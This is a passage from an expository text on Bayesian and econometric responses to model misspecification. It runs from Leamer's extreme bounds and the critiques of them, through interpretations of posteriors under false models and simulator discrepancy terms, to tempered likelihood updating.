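Random assignment makes M small by breaking the link between fertiliser and light, but Leamer denies that it makes M zero. He imagines a technician who takes a calculator into the field to generate random numbers. The calculator overheats in the sun and produces large numbers, which mean no fertiliser, while in the shade it produces small ones. The story is fanciful, but anyone who thinks something like it is possible should use an M above zero. On this view, experiments and observational studies differ in degree, though the difference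 can be very large.

### Planned and unplanned responses

The farmer who declares an M allows for a missing variable but does not look for it. In his 1989 paper, Leamer tried to describe what happens when analysts do look, and to separate the model changes they could have planned from those they could not.

His example is the choice between a straight line and a curve. Leamer counts the analyst's response to the data as planned if software adds a squared term whenever its t-statistic is large enough, or if the analyst looks at a plot to decide whether to add one or to choose among several kinds of curve. The response is unplanned if the analyst meant only to fit a line but notices a bend in the plot, or if the bend leads to a theoretical insight that changes how they analyse all later data. It is also unplanned if they take a large t-statistic on the squared term as a hint that some quite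 different variable is missing.

A response can be planned even when it depends on human judgement. One could show an analyst hundreds of invented plots and record which curve they choose for each to find the rule they follow. Statisticians could then evaluate this rule like any other method of estimation. The practical difficulty is that people take real data more seriously than invented data. Leamer compares this to asking someone what they would do if an attractive stranger proposed a rendezvous, since they might respond differently to a real proposal.

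Leamer gives two reasons why people depart from their plans. Their state of mind can change, temporarily with their mood or permanently with their expertise. Planning for every possible data set would also take too much effort, so sensible people plan only for the probable ones. Leamer draws two scatters of points for which a fitted line has the same t-statistics and explains the same proportion of the variation. One is an ordinary cloud, and the other has a shape so odd that no one would have planned for it.

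Leamer argues that a theory of criticism is impossible. An analyst could choose the best form of criticism only by knowing what change it should lead to. But an analyst who knew that could have planned the change, and then it would not be criticism in Leamer's sense.

The argument depends on his definition, and it proves less than it seems to. It rules out a theory of which new model to adopt, but not a theory of when to stop and think, because a signal to stop need not specify what comes next. Box's predictive check is such a signal. Leamer's doubts about such checks concern how well the signal works, not whether one can exist.

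An analyst can safely leave some thinking about the prior until the data are in. Leamer points out that with a small sample an analyst might as well leave out the doubtful variables, and with a large one might as well include them. The exact prior matters only for sample sizes in between. He therefore proposes statistics that indicate whether it is worth measuring the prior more carefully. Analysts who use these statistics see some features of the data before they state their prior. He guesses that this will not influence them much, and says an experiment could test that.

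### A discount for variables added later

In his 1983 paper, Leamer named the other kind of search after Sherlock Holmes, who thought it a mistake to theorise before having all the evidence. Someone who builds a theory after seeing the data, however, will find it hard to say how strongly the same data support it. Suppose an economist expects a positive coefficient, gets a negative one, and tries other variables until the sign changes. The final regression is evidence for a positive effect, but weaker evidence than its t-statistic suggests.

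Leamer's remedy is to require economists to keep to the uncertainty about bias that they first stated. The farmer who left out light stated a variance M for the bias β*. If light was the source of the bias, then β* = γr₁, where γ is the effect of light, so the farmer already had an implicit prior for γ. For a given r₁, that prior has mean zero and variance M/r₁², and the farmer must use it when adding light to the regression.

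Suppose a regression on 100 plots gives fertiliser a coefficient of −0.1. The farmer then measures the light and finds that the fertilised plots were shadier, with r₁ = −0.5. In a regression on both variables, light has a coefficient of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, and fertiliser one of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.11. The estimated effect of fertiliser is −0.1 plus half the effect of light. The discount multiplies the 0.6 by

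(M/r₁²) / (M/r₁² + 0.1²),

which is 0.8 if M is 0.01. The estimate for fertiliser is then −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.14.

| Standard deviation first declared for the bias | Estimated effect of fertiliser after adding light | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.96 |

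A farmer who expressed little doubt at first could report a narrow interval, but now gets little benefit from the new variable. The new regression is more useful to a farmer who expressed a lot of doubt and had to report a wide interval, because he can now take it almost at face value. This disadvantage of declaring a small M discourages people from overstating their confidence.

The discount acts only through the prior, so it is compatible with Hill's view that the likelihood does not depend on how anyone came to think of a model. Lindley advises asking what one would have thought without the data, and the discount makes this advice somewhat more concrete because the farmer wrote down part of the answer beforehand.

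It can, however, bind someone to an opinion that the data contradict. A farmer who declared a standard deviation of 0.05 for the bias has a prior for the effect of light with a standard deviation of 0.1. Allowing for sampling error, an estimate of 0.6 is more than four standard deviations from what this farmer expected. The prior has failed by Box's standard, and it is sensible to conclude that the farmer declared too small an M. Data on fertiliser and yield could not reveal this without data on light. Leamer's rule works best when the new variable matters about as much as the original doubt allowed.

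People can also evade the rule, because the declared M limits only the product of two quantities. An analyst can claim to have expected a large effect of light and a weak link between light and fertiliser. Leamer says some self-restraint will be necessary, and in the 1983 paper he admitted that the method requires a discipline he lacked himself. He also gives practical advice there that is easier to follow. He suggests that analysts ask, before looking at the data, what they would do if the most important coefficient had the wrong sign, and include from the start any variable this brings to mind. In a randomised experiment r₁ is close to zero, so analysts can explore extra variables with almost no penalty.

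### Extreme bounds

Leamer proposes that people who can't agree on a prior, or even commit to one of their own, report how much the conclusion depends on the prior. He calls an inference fragile if minor changes in the assumptions can reverse it. In the fertiliser example, the estimate moves from −0.1 towards 0.2 as the declared doubt increases from zero. These two numbers are the extreme bounds, since every normal prior centred on zero for the effect of light gives an estimate between them. A reader who knows only that light might not matter therefore cannot tell whether fertiliser helps.

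When several variables were doubtful, Leamer and his co-author Herman Leonard calculated the bounds over all linear combinations of them. Ericsson explains in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* that if they had only tried including and excluding each variable, the range would have depended on how the analyst defined the variables. For example, leaving out a wife's income has a different effect depending on whether the other variable is her husband's income or the couple's total.

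Leamer used the method to examine whether executions deter murder. His student Walter McManus had assembled 1950 murder rates for 44 American states, along with variables describing punishment, economic conditions and the population. A regression on all these variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then defined five kinds of reader by the variables they would be willing to drop.

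| Reader | Variables the reader considers important | Lowest estimate, murders per execution | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution only | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic conditions and population | −17.32 | 4.10 |

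A negative number means executions prevent murders. The first two readers find deterrence whatever they do with the doubtful variables, while each of the other three can find a model in which executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that no inference about deterrence from these data deserved belief. He had also set aside the possibility that states used the death penalty because they had many murders.

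Even the right winger's result is less secure than it looks, because the bounds show how the estimate varies across models but leave out sampling error. The highest estimate, −0.86, is very close to zero given the full regression's standard error of 7. Michael McAleer and Michael Veall later estimated standard errors for such bounds and, according to Ericsson, found that they could be large.

### Objections to the bounds

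McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, agreed that applied econometrics had serious problems but rejected Leamer's solution. They argued that extreme bounds come from highly arbitrary restrictions on a model's parameters. McAleer and Pagan, in a discussion paper of the same title, also showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic, which tests whether the doubtful variables jointly improve the fit. They concluded that the bounds add nothing to traditional methods, and that choosing which variables to call doubtful is as arbitrary as choosing which regressions to report.

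Ericsson gives the formula. Let b₁ be the estimate with all q doubtful variables included and b₀ the estimate with none. The bounds are

(b₁ + b₀)/2 ± ½ √(qF × d),

where d is the squared standard error of b₁ minus that of b₀, after adjusting both to the same noise level. For the farmer, q is 1, F is 36 and d is 0.0025, which gives 0.05 ± 0.15, or −0.1 to 0.2 as before. McAleer and Pagan are right that anyone with the output of both regressions can work this out. Published papers rarely print the second regression, however, and the reader who disagrees about which variables are doubtful needs yet another one.

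The more serious objection is that the bounds give weight to models that the data contradict. In one of Ericsson's examples, a variable has a true effect of 1. A second variable, which the analyst calls doubtful, has a true effect of −3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first. With 100 observations, the full regression estimates the first effect correctly, with a t-statistic above eight. Without the second variable, the estimate is −0.5. The bounds run from −0.5 to 1, so the result counts as fragile, although the smaller model leaves almost eight times as much variance unexplained. Leamer and Leonard had suggested considering only values reasonably compatible with the data, such as those inside a 95% likelihood region, which would exclude −0.5 in this example.

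A wrong result can also pass as robust. If a variable missing from every regression has a true effect of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the variable of interest, and the doubtful variable is irrelevant, both regressions will put the effect of interest near 1.5, so the bounds will be narrow and exclude the true value. The bounds reflect only the variables on the analyst's list, and M represents what the list leaves out, so narrow bounds are no reason to declare a small M.

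Hoover and Stephen Perez tested a stricter version of the method, which the economists Ross Levine and David Renelt had used to study economic growth. This version rejects a variable if the 95% interval for its coefficient includes zero in even one of many regressions. Hoover and Perez took 36 variables for 107 countries, chose some at random to be the true causes of growth, and simulated growth rates from them. They compared extreme bounds with a general-to-specific search, which starts with all the variables and removes them step by step, testing the model each time. The table shows how well each method found the true causes, relative to someone who already knew which variables to use.

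| True causes | Extreme bounds | General-to-specific search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

Extreme bounds analysis almost never accepted a false cause, but only because it rejected nearly every variable. It is clearly a bad way to choose variables. However, the comparison favored the winning method because the true causes were always among the 36 variables. In Leamer's notation, M was zero once all the true causes were in the regression, and economists studying real growth rates cannot count on that.

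Isaac Ehrlich had concluded in a 1975 study that executions deter murder. In *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, Ehrlich and Liu (1999) applied extreme bounds to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education and skills, in order to expose the method's flaws. They argued that economic theory should decide which variables an analyst may drop. Using similar data and a sensitivity analysis based on this principle, they found support for deterrence.

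Economic theory can rule out foolish regressions. But a reader who lets it decide resembles Leamer's rational maximiser, who finds that each execution prevents between 10 and 16 murders. The disagreement is about whether the bleeding heart has to accept the same theory, and we cannot settle that by assuming the theory in the analysis.

Leamer had answered the earlier critics in 1985. He said economists were already studying fragility, but in a disorganised way. Ehrlich's 1975 result had prompted many papers showing that it depended on which variables or observations an author included. Leamer wanted authors to do this systematically themselves. The later debate over deterrence supports him on this point, whatever the faults of his bounds. In 2007 *The Wall Street Journal* published an article claiming that each execution saves more than 70 lives. *Econometric Estimates of Deterrence of the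 Death Penalty* (2011) surveyed ten years of papers and showed that simple changes could produce quite different results from the same data.

### Better research design

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), agreed with Leamer about the problem but thought that economists had found a better solution. They credited the improvement in empirical work mainly to research design: randomised trials, and natural experiments in which some accident or rule decides who receives a treatment. For example, if a county subsidises fertiliser and its neighbour does not, farms just inside the border may use more of it than farms just outside, although soil and weather are the same on both sides.

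In Leamer's terms, a good design reduces M even if that means a larger S. If 400 farms near the border give S = 0.0025 and M = 0.0004, the total standard error is 0.054, compared with 0.1005 for the 10,000 plots with M = 0.01. Angrist and Pischke's answer is partly Leamer's own, because he had recommended experiments for this situation.

They disagreed about how much doubt remains. In a reply the same year, Leamer objected that the effect of a treatment may itself depend on circumstances that an experiment does not vary. A trial in a wet year may measure the effect of fertiliser in wet years perfectly and still mislead a farmer planning for a dry one. The design can make M nearly zero for the effect in wet years, but the farmer still needs an M for next year's crop. For some questions, including those about capital punishment, nobody can run a trial at all.

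### Many specifications and many analysts

Fast computing has since revived Leamer's idea of reporting many models at once. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), proposed that researchers list every specification they consider reasonable, run them all, and plot the estimates in order of size. In one example, they examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Most of the 1,728 specifications gave an estimate in the claimed direction, but very few gave a statistically significant one.

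A specification curve avoids two faults of extreme bounds. It includes only models that someone would defend, and it displays all the estimates, so one strange regression can't determine the result. But the proportion of specifications that show an effect is not the probability that the effect exists. If a researcher lists ten ways to measure income and only one way to measure education, the choice of income measure will dominate the curve. All the specifications may also omit the same variable.

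In many-analyst studies, other people choose the models. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, gave each of 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists one of two data sets. The average estimate clearly showed that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but individual estimates ranged from large negative effects to roughly zero, and a few were positive. The average effect of grass cover on the number of eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, yet about a third of the estimates were statistically significant, some positive and some negative.

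In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which choices matter. They asked 146 teams to estimate the effect on full-time employment of eligibility for an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

| Round | Width of the range containing the middle half of estimates |
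|---|---|
| Teams make most choices themselves | 3.1 percentage points |
| Teams receive a common research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| Teams also receive data that are already clean | 2.4 percentage points |

The common design did not make the teams agree, largely because many did not follow it exactly. Giving them prepared data did more to bring them closer to agreement. This complicates Angrist and Pischke's reply, since analysts using a design that looks precise must still decide which people to include and how to code their answers.

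The spread in the first round roughly indicates an uncertainty that no single team's standard error includes. If the estimates were normally distributed, a middle half 3.1 points wide would imply a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But this measures only the errors that differ between teams. Suppose each team's error has a part of its own and a part common to all teams because they use the same survey, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single estimate then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging all 146 reduces it to 2.0, and adding a thousand more teams using the same survey would hardly reduce it further.

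## What a posterior means when nobody believes the model

Even after trying every specification they can defend, analysts usually report a posterior from a model they know to be false. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, asks what the probabilities in such a posterior could mean, and calls this the interpretive problem. Suppose an analyst allows a coin only two rates of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives 0.6 a prior probability of 0.7. On the usual reading, 0.7 is the analyst's degree of belief that 0.6 is the right rate. But an analyst who is sure that neither rate is exactly right must give 0.6 a probability of 0, so 0.7 is incoherent as a degree of belief. A prior of 0 would be coherent but useless, because Bayes' theorem can never raise it.

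The problem is common in science. Meteorologists relate a tropical storm's highest wind speed Y to its lowest pressure X with the formula Y = α(1010 − X)^n plus an error. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so they know before measuring any storm that no values of α and n are exactly right. Similarly, linguists fit family trees in which languages split instantly and stay separate forever. If nobody can say what a prior is a belief about, it is unclear how background knowledge should shape the prior. Vassend suspects that this is partly why default priors have become popular.

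De Finetti saw parameters only as devices for stating opinions about observations, so he would not have asked whether 0.6 was true. But the two-rate model also implies that the proportion of heads will settle at 0.4 or 0.6. That is an opinion about observations, and the analyst doesn't believe it either. Morey and colleagues suggested stating odds between models, which do not imply that any model is true. Vassend answers that odds of 5 to 1 between two models that are neither true nor false need just as much explanation.

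### Belief under a supposition

One answer is that every probability in the analysis is a belief under the supposition that the model holds. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, begins with the likelihood. Anyone who supposes that a die is fair assigns probability 1/36 to two sixes in two rolls. This holds even if no perfectly fair die exists, so that probability can't be a physical property of an actual die. Ramsey had described conditional belief as adding a hypothesis to one's stock of knowledge and reasoning from there. Sprenger also lets the supposition override that knowledge. Someone who knows that a die is loaded can still imagine a world in which it is fair, and adopt the chances in that world as their conditional degrees of belief.

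Sprenger treats priors and posteriors in the same way. The 0.7 is then the analyst's degree of belief in a rate of 0.6, supposing that the coin has one of the two listed rates. The analyst can have this degree of belief while being sure that the coin has neither rate, because people can reason about suppositions they reject. Lindley made a similar point in reply to Sprott, that stated probabilities are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being right.

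Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that this account conflates hypothetical and subjunctive supposition, and fails once the two are separated. The difference can greatly affect a prior. For example, a gardener might know that a merchant filled an order half from a packet of dead seeds and half from a packet in which 60% germinate, and that such orders have yielded about three seedlings per ten seeds. A binomial analysis requires the gardener to suppose that all the seeds share one germination rate. If they suppose hypothetically that the seeds do share one, they keep the evidence of past yields and expect a rate near 0.3. If they ask subjunctively what would have happened had the merchant used only one packet, the rate is 0 or 0.6. An analyst who relies on supposition therefore has to say which kind they mean.

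The posterior describes a world that the analyst believes is not the actual one. Sprenger argues that idealised models can still guide predictions and decisions. But that depends on whether the supposed world resembles the actual one in the respect that matters, and the posterior contains no information about this. Someone can be practically certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.6, supposing the model is true, and still be foolish to bet on heads at the corresponding odds.

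### Belief about which candidate is closest

Another answer replaces "the rate is 0.6" with "0.6 is the best of the listed rates", which can be true. Vassend objects that the new statement does not give the data a definite probability. In the Kullback-Leibler sense, 0.6 is closer than 0.4 to every long-run proportion above one half. Someone who thought all proportions equally likely and then learned that 0.6 is closer would give heads a probability of 0.75, not 0.6. They also wouldn't consider the tosses independent, since a first head would raise the probability of a second to 0.78. The binomial likelihood assumes the old statement, so one can't combine it with a prior for the new one. Vassend finds this difficulty in a 2013 proposal by Walker, who suggested putting the prior on whichever parameter value has the smallest divergence from the data-generating process. Walker was aware of the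 mismatch.

Vassend's own solution still attaches the probability to the rate itself, but reads the 0.7 as the probability that 0.6 is the closest to the truth among the candidates, and revises the axioms of probability to fit this reading. The prior then makes sense, but with ordinary likelihoods the posterior can be far from anything a sensible person would believe about closeness. The table compares the posterior from the two-rate model, starting from even odds, with the probability that the long-run proportion is above one half for someone who starts with a uniform distribution over it.

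| Tosses | Heads | Odds on 0.6 in the two-rate model | Probability that 0.6 is closer than 0.4, from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 58 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 | 0.84 |

In each row the excess of heads over tails is one standard deviation for a fair coin, which is weak evidence that the proportion exceeds one half. It is overwhelming evidence only on the supposition that the proportion is 0.4 or 0.6. The odds therefore make sense as beliefs under a supposition but not as beliefs about closeness. (If one candidate were clearly closer, the two calculations would agree after enough tosses.)

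Vassend argues that the two interpretations are equivalent because each can be translated into the other. Niiniluoto (2021) thinks this is basically right but finds that the technical details need correcting. The coin example suggests that the equivalence cannot hold for every measure of closeness if the likelihoods stay the same.

What counts as closest also depends on what the model is for. For the merchant's mixed packets, a binomial rate of 0.3 gives the right average yield, a rate of 0.37 gives the right chance that a tray produces nothing, and only a rate of 0 gives the right chance of six or more seedlings. Vassend accepts this consequence and argues that practical aims partly determine whether a probability is rational.

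### Stating only the beliefs one holds

In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein questions whether a person needs a full model, because many of its details are conventional choices. Goldstein proposes that people state only what they believe and, like de Finetti, use expectations instead of probabilities as the basic quantities. Your expectation of X is the number c you would choose if your penalty were (X − c)². A probability is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so people can still state any probabilities they do hold.

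Bayes linear methods require only means, variances and covariances. When someone observes data D, their adjusted expectation of X is

E_D(X) = E(X) + Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ (D − E(D)).

The last bracket measures how far the data differ from what the person expected, and the factor before it determines how much of that difference carries over to the expectation of X. Suppose D is the number of seedlings in one tray of ten seeds and X the number in the next. A gardener expects 2 in each, with a variance of 2.29 and a covariance of 0.76. The adjusted expectation is then 2 + 0.33(D − 2), which is 2.3 after three seedlings and 4 after eight. The Beta(4,16) prior and binomial sampling model give the same answers because they imply the gardener's figures, but the gardener need not believe the model or even mention θ.

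A gardener who vaguely expects the counts to vary less can state a variance of 1.5 without giving a cause, and would then expect 2.5 seedlings after seeing three. The calculation can therefore include a suspicion that nobody has turned into a second model, provided the suspicion concerns a mean, a variance or a covariance. However, the adjusted variance doesn't depend on the observed count. With the first set of figures, the adjusted variance of X is 2.03 whether the first tray produces two seedlings or eight, although eight would be four standard deviations above expectation and should worry the gardener.

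Goldstein, who does not think the betting argument establishes conditioning, cannot remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the rule. By the time the data arrive, people have read more and thought more. He relies instead on a weaker principle, temporal sure preference. If you are sure that you will later prefer one small random penalty to another, you should not prefer the second to the first now. It follows that

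P_t(A) = P(A|B) + R.

Here P_t(A) is the probability you will actually give A at a later time t, after learning whether B happened. P(A|B) is your present probability for A conditional on whichever outcome occurs, and R is a random quantity with expectation zero in either case. A Bayesian analysis is thus a forecast of your own later judgement, with error R.

This permits changes of mind that nobody foresaw. After eight seedlings from ten seeds, the Beta(4,16) model gives a probability of 0.4 that an eleventh seed will sprout, but the gardener may reconsider and settle on 0.6. If, before planting, they had expected to settle on 0.6 after eight seedlings, R would have had an expectation of 0.2 given that result, and 0.4 would have been the wrong conditional probability. Temporal sure preference assumes that people trust their later judgement. An investigator who expects to be swayed by the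 hope of a publishable result might reasonably reject it.

### Simulators and the systems they represent

People can also state beliefs about the gap between a model and the world. In February 2005 a leading article in *The Guardian* put the chance that the Gulf Stream would shut down above 50%. Goldstein was fairly confident that no climate scientist had done an analysis that could support such a figure. A climate simulator provides evidence about the climate only when combined with a judgement of how far the simulator and the climate may differ.

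Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, describe the usual way to include that judgement, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan developed in 2001:

observation = simulator at its best setting + discrepancy + measurement error.

The discrepancy is an uncertain quantity with its own prior. It has much the same role as Leamer's misspecification variance, but it can differ between conditions.

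Suppose a simulator predicts that seedlings will be xt centimetres tall after t weeks, where x is an unknown growth rate. Real seedlings start growing at 5 centimetres a week but slow down as they crowd each other, so their average height is 5t − 0.5t². An analyst measures a hundred seedlings in each of the first three weeks, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and finds averages of exactly 4.5, 8 and 10.5. With a flat prior on x, the results depend on the discrepancy as follows.

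| Discrepancy in the analysis | Estimate of x | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 0.03 | 3.66 to 3.77 |
| Independent each week, standard deviation 1 cm | 3.71 | 0.27 | 3.19 to 4.24 |
| Proportional to time, standard deviation 1 cm per week | 3.71 | 1.00 | 1.75 to 5.68 |

Without a discrepancy term, the analyst is almost certain of a growth rate that is much too low, and measuring 10,000 seedlings a week would narrow the interval tenfold around the same wrong value. An independent discrepancy term widens the interval, but it still excludes 5. Only the third interval includes the seedlings' true initial growth rate.

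Discrepancy and parameter are hard to tell apart because the data show only their sum, as with effect and bias in Leamer's regression. A growth rate of 5 with a discrepancy of −0.5t² implies the same height every week as a rate of 4 with a discrepancy of t − 0.5t². Only the prior can separate the two, and a prior that favours small discrepancies will favour a rate near 3.7. A gardener who knows about crowding can do better by requiring the discrepancy to start near zero and become negative, which moves the estimate towards 5.

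The choice matters less for heights in the weeks already measured, but a great deal for later ones. In the fifth week the average height is 12.5 centimetres, while all three analyses predict 18.6. The widest of their 95% intervals, from the independent discrepancy, runs from 15.3 to 21.9. The proportional discrepancy, which left the most uncertainty about x, gives the same narrow interval for height as no discrepancy at all, because the data precisely determine the sum of x and the discrepancy's slope. A discrepancy term is itself a model and can also be misspecified.

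The approach has nevertheless worked well in industry. Goldstein and his colleagues built software that matches oil reservoir simulators to past production, with explicit terms for discrepancy. For a field with 650 wells, the previous best match had taken a year of one person's work. According to the firm that supplied the software, the program found a match four times as good, by the oil company's measure, in 32 runs of four hours each. This is strong evidence that the method finds good settings, but a close match to past production does not guarantee a good forecast.

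### Combining analyses of the ocean

Williamson and Goldstein used NEMO, a simulator of the world's oceans, to predict the average temperature about 1,405 metres down. They had temperature observations from four other depths and 400 runs of the simulator with different settings of its 21 inputs. Simulating 30 years took 7.5 hours on a supercomputer, so they used a statistical model called an emulator to approximate the simulator's output at settings they had not run.

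They did not believe their own analysis in detail. Adding an independent discrepancy to the simulator's output, for example, produces an ocean that need not obey the equations of fluid motion. They therefore repeated the analysis with other emulators, other priors and larger discrepancies, 72 versions in all, and treated the answers as data about the temperature y. The formula for combining them is again Bayes linear:

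E_G(y) = E(y) + Cov(y, G) Var(G)⁻¹ (G − E(G)),

where G contains the original answer and a summary of each of six groups of alternatives. Williamson and Goldstein prove that the result should be at least as close as the original answer, in expected squared distance, both to the real temperature and to the judgement the analyst will eventually reach. Unlike model averaging, the method does not require anyone to believe that one of the models is true. The weights are not probabilities either, and one group received a weight of −0.84.

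The original analysis gave 2.951°C and the combined analyses gave 2.921°C. The difference is small compared with the remaining standard deviation of about 0.15°C, so Williamson and Goldstein consider the original conclusion robust. They also calculate that combining the analyses reduced the variance by at least 14%. The three groups with large discrepancies received the largest weights, which suggests the choice of discrepancy mattered most.

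The proof takes the means, variances and covariances as given, and these are the weak point of the application. Williamson and Goldstein had no oceanographer to supply them, so they simulated 13,000 ocean temperatures from their own models and analysed each one in all 72 ways. If the models share a fault, the simulated temperatures have it too, and the covariances can't reveal it. Williamson and Goldstein also held back the observed temperature at the target depth, but they do not report which of the two estimates came closer to it.

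### Doubts outside the calculation

The Royal Statistical Society scheduled French's paper for reading at its conference in Bournemouth on 9 September 2026. French has been a Bayesian since 1971, but one of the paper's main purposes is to argue against Lindley's principle that people should express all uncertainty as probability, even though French "should dearly like it to be true".

In his account, a Bayesian analysis shows what an idealised "model scientist" would infer in an idealised world. Real scientists learn from it by analogy, as people learn from a parable. They must then judge whether the analysis is good enough to support a conclusion about the real world. The model cannot include the uncertainty in that judgement, because the judgement is a decision to stop modelling. Modelling that uncertainty would start the kind of regress that Bartholomew saw in ever larger models. Analysts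 have similar doubts about their choice of method and approximations, and can model those doubts only in part.

French wants scientists to report these doubts in words next to the posterior. They should give their reasons for each assumption so that readers can decide whether they would have made the same one. If surprising data led to a change of plan, scientists should be less confident in the conclusions but should rarely discard them. He also suggests publishing tables that compare a model's predictions with what happened. Over many studies, a scientific community would learn from these tables how far to trust a result, but one table would not be enough. He thinks unreported uncertainty may explain some failures to replicate published findings, though he does not estimate how many.

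The regress shows that no analysis can contain every doubt about itself, but a reader may still be able to put a number on the doubts that remain. If 20 of the last 100 nominal 95% intervals in some field had turned out to be wrong, a reader could reasonably give the next one a 0.8 probability of being right without modelling why the others failed. French's tables would provide such a record. The reader would still have to judge that the next study resembles the earlier ones, and would then face French's problem again. His practical advice is sound in either case, because readers can't learn from a single probability which assumption to examine.

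### Beliefs that others can check

In August 2026 Sumpter proposed that rational beliefs must be coherent and must also answer to other people and a shared world. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked what it takes to understand another person's beliefs. Davidson's principle of charity requires us to interpret people as largely rational and right. Through triangulation, people fix what their beliefs are about by responding to the same events and to each other. A reader could learn nothing about someone's beliefs about football from a notebook of coherent probabilities that never refers to football.

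Sumpter finds both requirements in good statistical practice. Analysts who ask experts for a prior are being charitable, because they assume the experts are mostly right. Those who base a prior on the frequencies of related cases are triangulating. He also argues that conditioning is not really learning, because a joint distribution, like Leamer's plan, already fixes the response to every data set. He thinks people learn when they replace the distribution, and that they should do so in ways others can understand and check.

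On this basis Sumpter reverses Box's slogan and says that most models are correct, which is why they are useful. He means that a model in serious use is already largely true. That may make the posterior easier to interpret for the storm formula, if some values of α and n are nearly right. It does not help the analyst who allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads for a fair coin.

The proposal is weaker than it looks as a test of models. Sumpter says charity and triangulation are conditions for having definite beliefs, so they hold for any belief system, "well or badly run". They therefore can't distinguish a good model from a bad one that everybody understands. The practices he associates with them, such as replication and comparing data from different sources, can make that distinction, but they do so by exposing mistakes.

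Sumpter's own example shows why people need such checks. Joe writes down the result of every shot his football team takes, while his daughter Jen follows only the running totals, which don't show the order of the shots. Jen suspects that teams tend to miss just after scoring, so she goes through her father's records and finds a scoring rate of 0.0955 after a goal and 0.1005 after a miss. Joe readily agrees that she is right. Sumpter treats this as a discovery and says that a formal comparison of models would support it. But a difference that small would reach two standard errors only after about 160,000 shots, which Joe would have needed about 200 years to record at fifteen shots a match and one match a week.

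## Changing the updating rule or the decision rule

French would keep Bayes' theorem and have scientists write their doubts next to the posterior. Other researchers accept that the model is false. Some replace the rule that turns a prior and data into a posterior, and others replace the rule for choosing an action.

### Giving the data less weight

Tempered updating raises the likelihood to a power before combining it with the prior:

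posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

The exponent η (eta) is called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' theorem, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. Suppose the gardener with the Beta(4,16) prior sees eight of ten seeds germinate. At η = 0.5, the likelihood θ⁸(1 − θ)² becomes θ⁴(1 − θ), as though she had seen four of five seeds germinate.

| Learning rate | Distribution for θ | Mean | Standard deviation |
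|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(12,18) | 0.40 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | Beta(8,17) | 0.32 | 0.091 |
| 0 (the prior) | Beta(4,16) | 0.20 | 0.087 |

Tempering moved the estimate back towards the prior, which is the wrong direction if the prior is at fault. In Box's check, this result counted against the prior, because the binomial family includes a rate of 0.8.

The method is meant for doubts about the sampling model, and it can work well for them. In the laboratory that assumed a variance of 1 when the measurements had a variance of 4, η = 0.25 makes the posterior variance four times as large and gives the 95% interval the correct coverage. But if the same model also covers a second instrument whose variance is 1, that instrument's interval becomes twice as wide as it should be. Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter, and describes methods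 that reshape the log-likelihood to agree with the sandwich formula.

Tempering also loses part of coherence. With a fixed η, the gardener gets the same result whether they update after each seed or after all ten. But that result is not the conditional probability implied by the prior and sampling model. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an eleventh seed germinates, and its sale is cancelled unless exactly eight of the first ten do. Before planting, the prior and sampling model imply a fair price of 40 cents. After eight successes, the tempering gardener values the ticket at 32 cents, so an opponent can sell it to them at the first price and buy it back at the second. The opponent can plan these trades because the gardener has announced η in advance, which wouldn't be possible with someone who changed their mind in surprise.

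The gardener could refuse the first bet by saying that they never believed the model. They would then need another source of probabilities, but tempering offers two ways to calculate them, with different results. The probability that the first two seeds both germinate is 0.048 if the gardener averages θ² over the prior. It is 0.044 if they multiply 0.2 by the 0.22 they would give the second seed after seeing the first succeed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this mismatch is general.

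If the gardener settles on the step-by-step predictions, the gardener is coherent again. But an ordinary Bayesian with a Beta(8,32) prior, who was more confident from the start that the rate was near 0.2, would make exactly the same predictions. In this example, then, tempering represents more confidence in the prior and does not represent any doubt about the binomial family.

### A regression with too many easy points

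Grünwald and van Ommen tested tempering on a regression that ordinary updating gets badly wrong. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On tails, they drew 50 explanatory variables from standard normal distributions and set

Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

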